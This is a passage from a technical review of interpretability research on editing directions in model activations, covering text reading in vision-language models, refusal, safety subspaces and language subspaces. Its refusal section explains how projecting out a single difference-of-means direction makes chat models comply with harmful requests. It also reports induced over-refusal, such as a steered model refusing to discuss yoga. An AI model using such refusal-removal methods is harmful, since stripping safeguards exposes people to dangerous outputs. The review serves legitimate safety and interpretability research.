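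Steinberg and Gal suggest that counting improved because reading competes with it for room in the residual stream. The evidence for this is thin. Of the 14 edits they tried on this model, eight improved counting and six made it worse. Adding layer 20 to a five-component edit of layers 17 to 19 turned a gain of 4.3 points into a loss of 18.5. Their tables also give conflicting results for some edits. For three components over layers 17 to 20, one table shows a gain of 2.1 points and another a loss of 3.5. The gain of 6.9 points was the best of the 14 results, so it may be partly due to luck.

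### Mixed results in other models

The other four models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows percentage scores before and after some of the edits.

| Model | Layers edited | Components per layer | Fall in reading (points) | Counting | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16–20 | 3 | 76.3 | 91.4 → 98.3 | 81.5 → 80.5 | 75 → 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18 | 5 | 72.7 | 91.4 → 91.9 | 81.5 → 81.5 | 75 → 62 |
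| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 5 | 74.4 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82 → 79 | 72 → 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 5 | 31.4 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78 → 72 | 66 → 60 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 3 | 38.6 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49 | 66 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 5 | 54.6 | 78.9 → 29.2 | 69.2 → 4 | 64 → 6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 19–22 | 5 | 73.2 | 78.9 → 78.4 | 69.2 → 65.5 | 64 → 65 |

Steinberg and Gal don't make clear whether their figures for reading ability in the 2B, 8B and Phi-4 models are scores or drops in score. The figures are consistent with the rest of the paper only if they are drops, so the table lists them as drops.

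Even in the 4B model, the effect on general questions depended heavily on the layer. Removing five components at layer 18 lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the same edit at layer 17 or 19 lowered it by one to three. The 8B model still read 42.3% of the text after the layer-17 edit, compared with about 20% for the 4B model, perhaps because wider models store information more redundantly. Editing layers 17 to 19 suppressed the 8B model's reading more strongly but lowered its accuracy on general questions by 14 points, whereas the same edit raised the 4B model's accuracy by one point.

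Phi-4 lost 13 points on spatial questions when an edit moderately reduced its reading score. A wider edit, over layers 3 to 9, cut its reading score by 64 points but also lowered its scores to 40.7% on counting and 22% on spatial questions. Because these other skills also declined, Phi-4's loss of reading does not count as a collapse in the sense used here.

Steinberg and Gal also applied the EgoTextVQA directions to OCRBench, which contains printed, distorted and artistic text, and InfoVQA, which consists of infographics. InternVL's reading score fell by up to 69 points on OCRBench and 29 on InfoVQA, Qwen3-VL-4B's by up to 30.8 and 22, and Phi-4's by up to 4 and 18. Each figure is the largest fall at any layer. For Qwen3-VL-4B, that was layer 18 on EgoTextVQA, layer 30 on OCRBench and layer 4 on InfoVQA. Choosing the worst layer after seeing the results exaggerates the effect, so Phi-4's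 4-point fall is weak evidence that the directions transfer, but InternVL's 69-point fall is much too large to explain this way.

### Is reading inseparable from vision in InternVL?

Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences between models to how image information enters the language model. Qwen3-VL adds features from several depths of its image encoder to the first three layers of the language model, while Phi-4 and InternVL feed in all the image features at the start. They argue that Phi-4 and InternVL must therefore process text early, and that in InternVL reading is then tightly coupled with the rest of vision.

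The paper's main evidence comes from layers 2 and 3 of InternVL. Removing one component at layer 2 cut reading scores by 68 points, but accuracy on spatial questions also fell from 69.2% to 25%. With five components removed, accuracy fell to 4% on spatial questions and 6% on general questions. Scores this low suggest the model had stopped giving usable answers of any kind.

However, a result in Steinberg and Gal's appendix shows that reading in InternVL can be separated from the other skills by editing later layers. Removing five components at each of layers 19 to 22 cut the reading score by 73.2 points, almost as much as the most effective early edit, which cut it by 76.8. Scores fell by half a point on counting and 3.7 on spatial questions, and rose by one on general questions. This edit is about as selective as the best one in Qwen3-VL-4B. Steinberg and Gal list it among their control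 edits, as evidence that layers other than 2 and 3 have little effect on the remaining skills.

This makes sense because at layer 2 the language model has barely begun to process the image, so damage to the visual information there affects everything the model does with it later. By layer 19, the model may have already extracted the text and be passing it on separately.

The 73.2-point drop in reading calls for caution, because removing three components over the wider range of layers 17 to 24 cut reading by only 29.9 points. Either the fourth and fifth components have a large effect or one of the figures is wrong, so someone should repeat the experiment. If the 73.2-point drop holds up, the collapse of the other skills when Steinberg and Gal edited layer 2 is due more to the choice of layer than to how InternVL reads.

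### Reading, detecting text or copying?

Removing one component per layer cut Qwen3-VL-4B's reading by 86.1 points. That component probably carries something reading depends on, such as a signal that text is present, rather than the words themselves. One component gives only a single number per token, which can hardly distinguish thousands of words, and CLIP's reading worked best with 64 dimensions. Steinberg and Gal's method is well suited to finding such a signal because the original image in every pair contains text and the copy doesn't. The effects of particular words differ from image to image, so they are more likely to end up in later components.

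Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* that a model can detect text without reading it. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on images with words hidden in their coarse structure, which people can read by squinting but the model usually misses. Linear probes on its image encoder scored 0.956 to 0.981 at distinguishing images with hidden text from matching images without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at most 0.718 for Chinese characters and 0.612 for Latin letters when identifying which of ten characters was present. The score for Chinese characters rose to 0.774 when the probes received only the patches that contained the character.

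The removed directions might also be used for copying in general, including copying from written text. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, searched for "OCR (optical character recognition) heads", attention heads that focus on the part of the image containing the text the model is about to write. Masking the top 20 in Qwen2-VL-7B cut its score on questions about scanned documents from 76.3 to 59.7, while masking 20 random heads left it at 75.1. On two sets of text-only questions, masking the OCR heads lowered the score by only one to two points.

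Baek and colleagues found that OCR heads overlap with retrieval heads, which copy words from a text prompt. Of all the heads in either group, 34.7% were in both. If the groups were the same size, they would share about half their members, so the paper's conclusion that they are "clearly distinct" seems too strong.

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the top 20 OCR heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Ablating the top 20 OCR heads cut the model's recall of a sentence hidden in a long written text from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40. In the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, ablating 20 had no such effect. Ablating the 27 heads that mattered most for tables cut recall from 1.00 to 0.41, and ablating the 27 that mattered most for formulas cut it to 0.34, but ablating the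 27 that mattered most for running text cut it only to 0.97. Reading text in images and retrieving information from written text therefore seem to rely on many of the same heads, but not all.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) found in four models that the heads needed for reading produce meaningful features for every part of an image, including parts without text (*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*). They used the same subspace to replace a tractor with a revolver in a model's representation of a photograph.

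However, removing heads can have a very different effect from removing directions. Steinberg and Gal ablated the 93 of Qwen3-VL-4B's 720 heads that attended more to text than to the background, and reading performance fell by only 8.2 points. This may be because other heads write the same information into the residual stream, where a projection would remove it whichever head wrote it.

None of Steinberg and Gal's tests of other skills required the model to copy words from a text prompt. The edited Qwen3-VL-4B may therefore have lost a general ability to copy strings, not just the ability to read them in images. A simple test would be to ask it to repeat a sentence from its prompt.

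## Is refusal carried by a single direction?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests they consider harmful. In each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction whose removal stopped most refusals. Other researchers have reproduced the result but disagree about what the direction represents and whether it is the only one.

### The difference between two means

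Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean over harmful instructions) − (mean over harmless instructions)

They computed this difference of means at many points in the network, then used a separate set of instructions to pick the one vector, r, that controlled refusal best and changed other behaviour least. Projecting out the difference of means for any yes-or-no label hides that label from linear probes at the same point. Projecting out r was therefore bound to hide from those probes whether an instruction was harmful, but it was not guaranteed to stop the models refusing.

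Arditi and colleagues tested whether r was necessary for refusal by projecting it out while the models answered 100 new harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but now often complied. To test whether r was sufficient, they added it while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because a reply without such a phrase could still be nonsense, they also had a second model judge whether each answer was unsafe.

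The replication *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that projecting out the difference of means lowered refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while projecting out a random direction as a control changed nothing.

Removing the refusal direction did little damage to other capabilities. In the largest model of each of the five families that Arditi and colleagues studied, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, however, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

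These models lost a disposition, since they must already have had the knowledge behind the answers they refused to give. Refusal is therefore a poor guide to whether a skill such as arithmetic could disappear in the same way.

The direction also didn't account for every refusal. The three Llama-2 models normally run with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. With this prompt, the edited models gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of requests, compared with more than 60% without it.

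### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averaging to look for directions that stop refusal when removed and cause it when added. They penalised directions whose removal changed the answers to harmless requests. Removing the resulting directions hurt TruthfulQA scores 40% less, on average, than removing the difference-of-means direction. So removing refusal probably didn't have to cause all the damage Arditi and colleagues saw, and their vector seems to have contained something besides refusal.

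Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. The regions are cones. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, the cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative and at least one positive.

In two dimensions this is a quarter of the plane. It includes 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂. A subspace would include both, but if b₁ and b₂ each promote refusal, their effects oppose each other in the second combination, which may therefore do nothing.

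"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. To test each cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and removed them one at a time. The weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models, so five is a generous count. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

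A cone of refusal directions does not rule out a single refusal direction, because a model that decides by a single number can have a cone too. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of the components along b₁ and b₂ exceeds 1.5, and a harmful request produces the activation (1, 1), with a sum of 2. Removing the component along b₁ leaves (0, 1), with a sum of 1, so the model complies. Removing the component along b₂, or along any direction between the two, also leaves a sum of at most 1. Adding a large enough multiple of any of these directions to a harmless activation causes refusal. Every direction in the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂ therefore controls refusal, even though the decision depends only on the component along (1, 1).

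Whether refusal has several mechanisms depends on how the directions interact. If r and v are perpendicular, projecting out v leaves the component along r unchanged, but only at the point of the edit. If a later layer uses the component along v to compute what it adds along r, removing v early also reduces the component along r later. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

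They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions satisfy it if removing either one does not change the cosine between the other and the activations at any layer. This also rules out indirect effects through nonlinear parts of the network. They found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each new one controlled refusal less well than the last, but still clearly better than a random direction. In the small Gemma model, removing more of them at once stopped more refusals, and removing four stopped more than removing the difference of means.

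Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results show that several separate signals contribute to it, but not that the model makes several separate decisions, because in the toy model too, b₁ and b₂ could come from unrelated parts of the network before a later layer adds them up. The search may also have favoured similar directions, because they used the same target answers throughout and had produced those answers by manipulating the difference of means. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

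### Harmfulness or refusal?

Arditi and colleagues said that the meaning of their direction was unclear, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Their method can't distinguish these from refusal, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that models had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the answer, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. The activations for a harmful request that the model answered therefore grouped with those for harmful requests at the first position and with those for accepted requests at the second.

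Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse it. To distinguish the two directions, they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

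The first half of this result is more convincing than the second. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a refusal word, so a direction that promotes refusal words would produce it whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. A reader raised a similar point in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a "shallow" way, by directly eliciting refusal tokens.

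Other evidence also suggests that the harm and refusal directions are distinct. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, so projecting either direction onto the other keeps less than 3% of its squared length. Activations along the harm direction still separated harmful from harmless requests very clearly. In *HARC* (2026), the similarity between the two directions varied with layer depth, and in Llama-3.1-8B they diverged most in the late layers. The same overall structure appeared in five model families.

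If this is right, a model that has lost its refusal direction may still represent a harmful request as harmful. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal signal of harm largely survived further training that taught it to accept harmful requests.

### Do all refusals share a direction?

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because they lack the information, the request is incomplete, or it assumes the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

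When added, however, the directions had similar effects. On a test set of half harmful and half benign requests, all 11 raised Gemma's refusal rate to at least 92% on both halves. The style of refusal varied. One direction produced remarks about not being human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced warnings about safety or the law. The refusal rates were similar partly because the intervention was strong, since any two directions look equally effective once the model refuses nearly everything. Among the exceptions, the direction for incomplete requests raised refusal of harmful requests to only 65% in Llama-3-8B and 50% in Qwen-7B.

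Joad and colleagues also removed the directions and counted how many of the harmful requests each model had previously refused it now answered. Gemma answered at most 14% of them when any one of the 11 directions was removed, but 81% when the removed direction was computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal. Removing the mixed direction led Qwen to answer 87% and Llama 70%.

A shared component would explain this. Suppose each of the 11 directions is an equal mix of one common direction and one specific to its kind. Any two of them would then have a cosine of 0.5. Projecting out one of them leaves half of the common direction's squared length. The specific parts mostly cancel when the 11 directions are averaged, so projecting out the average leaves about 8%. On this account, refusal has a main direction, but a narrow set of examples gives a poor estimate of it.

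Even so, the figures for individual directions are surprisingly low. The direction computed from ordinary safety refusals changed only 14% of refusals in Llama-3-8B, a model in which Arditi and colleagues had found an effective direction using harmful and harmless instructions. Elsewhere in their paper, Joad and colleagues say that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse but leaves 30% to 50% of some other kinds of refusal. It's hard to see how both results can be right unless the tests differed in some important way.

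In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of refusal with closer control over wording. They wrote 213 sets of four requests, with each set on a single topic. In each set, one request asked about something nonexistent or unknowable, one asked for something unsafe, and the other two were nearly identical counterparts that the model should answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, higher than Joad and colleagues' typical figures. Matched topics may account for some of the difference.

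A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and that later layers supply the reason. The probe results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

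### Varying the dose

Most of these experiments either remove a direction entirely or add a large amount of it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how refusal changes with the amount. They found that appending a single word associated with harm makes models refuse more often, even if the word is unrelated to the request. Across eight models, this raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points on requests that all of them had previously answered.

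To find the direction responsible, Zhang and colleagues added words to the end of 96 requests, using 24 pairs that each had a harm-related word and a neutral word of matching length. For every combination of request and pair, they subtracted the activation for the neutral word from the activation for the harm-related one, then averaged the differences. The subtraction cancels the effects of the request itself and of having a stray word at the end. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, the average difference accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences, twice as much as everything specific to particular words.

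Subtracting 1.5 times this average shift from requests with an added word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, which undid 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Adding 1.5 times the shift to the original requests raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Adding or subtracting half as much always had a smaller effect in the same direction.

Random directions of the same length, perpendicular to the fitted one, changed refusal by at most 2 points. As a stricter control, Zhang and colleagues scaled up random directions by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, until they altered the model's predictions on benign requests as much as the fitted direction did. The scaled-up directions still affected refusal less than the fitted direction in every model.

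This is good evidence that refusal varies smoothly along one direction, in both senses, but it doesn't rule out other directions that would do the same. It also suggests that the direction doesn't simply represent the model's assessment of a request, since words that don't change the request can move activations along it.

### Is there a safety subspace in the weights?

Some methods try to keep a model safe during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) by protecting a "safety subspace" of its weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that no such subspace exists separately from the directions the model uses to learn anything else.

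One study calculated how alignment training, the stage that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. It used the directions in which the weights had changed most as the candidate safety subspace. It then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay in this subspace. As a control, it did the same with random subspaces of equal rank.

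Keeping the subspace preserved more of the fine-tuning effect than keeping a random one, both for harmful behaviour and for maths. A subspace specific to safety should matter for learning harmful behaviour but not for learning maths. The table converts the scores into the share of the full fine-tuning effect that remained when half of the available directions were kept. Another language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

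| Model | Maths gain kept: alignment subspace | Maths gain kept: random subspace | Harmfulness gain kept: alignment subspace | Harmfulness gain kept: random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

In the reverse experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, then removed the candidate subspace from the weight change. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced maths performance more than removing random directions did. They conclude that the subspace consists of directions in which any training has a large effect.

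That conclusion seems mostly right, although the claim that the subspace amplifies helpful and harmful behaviour "equally" is too strong. In Llama-2 7B, the alignment subspace kept twice as much of the harmful learning as a random subspace did, but only a fifth more of the maths learning. Its advantage over a random subspace was also larger for harmful learning in the three Qwen models, though the maths gains there were small and the scores were rounded. The subspace may therefore be somewhat specific to safety without being separate from general learning.

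Alignment training teaches models much besides safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests with a subspace taken from training on safe answers alone. This was a weak test because that training hardly made the models safe. Llama-2 7B had a harmfulness score of 4.27 before any alignment, 3.54 after the safety training, and 1.74 in its ordinary aligned version.

They also looked for a safety subspace in activations by comparing the main directions of variation for maths problems and for two sets of harmful text. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths. But this comparison can't detect the kind of direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Suppose harmful requests produce activations u plus noise, and harmless ones produce −u plus the same noise. Both groups vary in the same subspace, so their overlap is perfect, yet the sign of the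 component along u tells them apart.

### Local control and a stable subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues do not dispute that a single direction can control refusal. They distinguish this "local" control, which applies to one version of a model and one kind of prompt, from a safety-specific subspace that stays the same as the model is trained further. Experiments that add or remove a direction establish only local control.

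The distinction is sound, but specificity and stability are separate questions with different evidence. Removing the refusal direction left most benchmark scores nearly unchanged, so within a given model its effect is fairly specific, at least to refusal. Safety is broader than refusal and includes whether the answers a model gives are harmful. *LSSF* (2026) argues for specificity in the weights as well: adding a low-rank part of a safety update to a model made it safer with little effect on its general abilities. This is compatible with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, because a particular change within a subspace can affect mainly safety even if other training uses the same subspace for other purposes.

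The stability of the refusal direction seems to depend on the training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examined published versions of the open model OLMo from successive training stages. A working refusal direction was present after the first stage of chat training and kept almost the same orientation through the later stages. By contrast, *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction drifted during instruction fine-tuning in all three models it tested, with the most drift early on.

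A model's refusal direction can drift without making the model less safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, while mixing in examples of refusals and of normal answers to harmless requests. In Mistral-7B, this lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 51 points compared with the original model, but the model also refused many more benign requests. Another method, which trained the model to match its original predictions on the same examples, lowered the rate by only 5 points but preserved the original refusal direction better.

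The Llama-3-8B model trained on the examples mostly continued to refuse even after Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed a new refusal direction for it and projected that out. They always measured the direction at the same place in the network, so a better one may have existed elsewhere. If none did, a model can learn to refuse in a way that no single direction controls. Some developers now aim for this. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that left four to six directions per model, each able to cause strong refusal by itself.

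## Does removing language directions remove language?

A multilingual model has to recognise the language it is reading, choose a language to answer in, and use each language well enough to solve problems in it. Several groups have projected out the directions that distinguish languages, hoping to separate language from meaning. These edits can change the language of the answer, but a retrained probe can often still identify the text's language. There seems to be no clear case of a projection removing a model's ability to use one language.

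### Building a language subspace

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, averaged a model's vectors for 10,000 sentences in each language. They put the averages side by side as the columns of a matrix M, then split M into a vector μ that all the languages share and a subspace in which they differ:

M ≈ μ1ᵀ + UΓᵀ

Here 1 is a column of ones, the r columns of U are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to μ, and each row of Γ holds one language's coordinates along the columns of U. To find U, the method subtracts the average column from every column of M and applies singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the columns differ along them. It keeps the first r directions, then adjusts μ to be perpendicular to them. As with any class means, r is at most one less than the number of languages,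 so eleven languages give at most ten directions.

Suppose three languages have the averages (4, 1, 0), (4, −1, 0) and (4, 0, 3). They differ only in the second and third coordinates, so U spans those two and μ is (4, 0, 0). Projecting out U moves all three averages to μ.

Xie and colleagues wanted to improve sentence retrieval, where a model looks for a sentence's translation by finding the closest vector. Vectors tend to cluster by language regardless of meaning, which makes translations harder to find. Removing the language subspace raised average retrieval accuracy over 36 languages from 37.5% to 44.6% for a multilingual version of BERT and from 57.7% to 65.1% for XLM-R, a similar model. It barely changed accuracy for LaBSE, which already scored 95.5% because its developers had trained it on translated pairs. The gain was largest when the model had to pick answers from a pool in eleven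 languages, where a standard ranking score rose from 23.4 to 45.9.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a newer embedding model. Erasing language with LEACE raised scores a lot on a few of 28 translation-matching tasks, changed them by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 on more than half of the tasks, and never lowered a score by more than 0.01.

### Less language, better reasoning?

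Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, applied the same construction to models that write answers. They suspected that language-specific signals interfere with reasoning, so they weakened the language subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it again in the upper layers, where it is needed to keep the output in the right language.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in each of eleven languages. Average accuracy rose in all ten, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points. On a test of common sense, it rose by up to 5.9 points. The share of answers in the language of the question usually stayed the same or increased. When they removed more of the subspace without restoring it, accuracy kept improving, but the models increasingly answered in English. Removing it in the upper layers sharply reduced the share of answers in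 the language of the question.

The size of the gains is hard to judge. According to Punglia and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues' released code tries many edit strengths, picks the best pair separately for each language, and doesn't include "no edit" as an option. They caution that the published numbers may come from a different version. But if Zhao and colleagues chose the strengths on the same 250 problems they reported, this selection alone could produce gains of a point or two by chance. English accuracy also rose by 5.6 points in one model, which is odd because the projection hardly moved the English activations in the model Zhao and colleagues plotted.

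### What the subspaces miss

Punglia and colleagues asked whether such a subspace contains a model's information about language. For four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they built subspaces from 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset, machine-translated from English into ten other languages. They tested the subspaces on MGSM, which covers the same eleven languages.

Besides the mean-based subspace, they built a *within-problem* subspace. For each problem, they subtracted the average activation over its eleven translations, scaled what remained to length 1, and took the principal components of the results. The mean-based method finds stable offsets between languages, while this one is meant to find changes in activation that recur whenever a problem is translated. It can also supply more than ten directions.

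They first measured how much of the change caused by translating a problem each subspace captures. The share was smallest a little over halfway through each network. At those layers, each subspace captured less than half of the change on MGSM (24% to 45% for the ten mean-based directions and 30% to 46% for the ten within-problem directions). The shares were higher on MATH problems held out from the fitting, at 42% to 59% and 48% to 61%, so some of what the subspaces capture is specific to the material used to build them.

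In two of the four models, ten high-variance directions found without language labels captured slightly more of the change on MGSM than the mean-based directions did, so high capture isn't specific to language either.

Next, they projected out ten directions at one layer and used linear probes to try to identify the language. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The middle columns show the accuracy of a frozen probe after each kind of removal.

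| Model | Mean-based | Within-problem | High variance, no labels | Random | Retrained probe, lowest in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 99.9% |

The retrained probes identified the language almost perfectly whichever subspace was removed, even one with 100 dimensions. The frozen probes did badly in three models, but in two of those, removing the directions found without language labels lowered accuracy more than removing the mean-based ones. In R1-Distill, the frozen probe was more accurate with 100 within-problem directions removed (99.5%) than with ten removed.

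### Why the theorem doesn't rule this out

Removing ten directions is always enough to hide eleven languages from linear probes, but only on activations whose means the projection has made equal. The 99.7% doesn't contradict this theorem because, according to their appendix, Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspaces to MATH, then trained and tested the probes entirely on MGSM. Their MATH data has machine-translated competition problems, while MGSM has professionally translated problems for children, so the differences between languages may not point in quite the same directions in both datasets.

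In the toy example, suppose that on new text the first two languages have average activations of (4.1, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0). Projecting out the old subspace leaves (4.1, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0). These averages differ by just 0.1, but if activations vary along the first coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.02, a new probe with a threshold halfway between them is right 99.4% of the time. A frozen probe that relied on the second coordinate would be useless.

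Real models seem to have many such small but reliable differences. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* found that low-variance directions identify languages in the Qwen3 models, BLOOM-7.1B and SmolLM3-3B. Language also remains identifiable across layers. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) compared translated sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French in Llama 3.2 1B. At the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

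The MGSM result thus shows that removing a language subspace built on one kind of text doesn't erase language from another kind. It doesn't show that language needs more than ten directions within either dataset. For the within-problem subspace, the guarantee doesn't hold even on MATH, because its directions don't have to cover all the differences between the averages.

Erasure may carry over only partly to languages that were not used to fit it. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) fitted LEACE to twelve languages and plotted sentences from a different dataset. The twelve languages mixed together, but six languages left out of the fitting stayed partly clustered. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a probe would find.

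Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, fitted LEACE to one set of image captions and tested a 13-language classifier on another. After erasure, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 3% and 5%, which is below chance. It is unclear from the paper which set the new classifier was trained on. If it was trained on the captions used to fit the erasure, the theorem guarantees that it had nothing to learn, and its failure on the second set would be uninformative.

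### Right answers in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues also tested how such edits change the answers of Qwen2.5-7B. They tried 37 versions, varying the subspace, its rank, and the type and strength of the edit. They measured accuracy, the share of answers in the language of the question, and *joint accuracy*, the share of answers that are both correct and in that language.

| Edit | Accuracy | Right language | Joint accuracy |
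|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten mean-based directions, half the usual dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One mean-based direction, usual dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit that raised accuracy the most, by about 3 points, also put nearly a fifth of the answers in the wrong language, so fewer answers were both correct and in the right language than without the edit.

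Only the one-direction edit convincingly improved joint accuracy, by 1.60 points. According to the appendix, three of the 37 edits improved on the baseline, and one of those improvements remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Punglia and colleagues chose the best edit using the same problems they used to measure its gain, so they rightly say that the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

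These edits also fall well short of removal. They usually subtract 30% of the component in layers 10 to 19 and add 30% in layers 20 to 27. Shrinking a component without zeroing it destroys no information, so the behavioural results show the effect of weakening and then strengthening language signals, but not whether the model could manage without them.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the length limit. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and the unedited model reached that limit on 79% of the Telugu answers and 37% of the Bengali ones. English usually needs fewer tokens than either language, so a model that switches to English is more likely to finish its answer.

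Punglia and colleagues also tested whether the language of the context could cause the same tradeoff without editing the activations. They kept each question in its original language but put the worked examples and the answer cue into English or Chinese. In Qwen2.5, English raised accuracy by 1.8 points and Chinese by 3.4, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points, respectively. Accuracy rose in eight of ten combinations of model setting and prompt language, and joint accuracy fell in all ten.

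They suggest that the edits, like the prompts, push the model into a language in which it solves the problems more easily. This is plausible, but similar gains don't prove a common cause. The prompts changed the language of far more answers than the edit did, though the gains were about the same size, and the one-direction edit improved accuracy while barely changing the language of the answers.

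Explicitly telling the model to answer in the language of the question largely undid the harm from the English examples. With both the examples and the instruction, GLM-Z1's joint accuracy was 72.5% in one run and 72.0% in another, about the same on average as with ordinary prompts (70.4% and 73.8%).

In a further test in the appendix, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 27 points when the question itself was also in English. Most of its difficulty with other languages therefore seems to come from reading the problem, and weakening the language subspace barely helped with that.

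### Recognising, choosing and using a language

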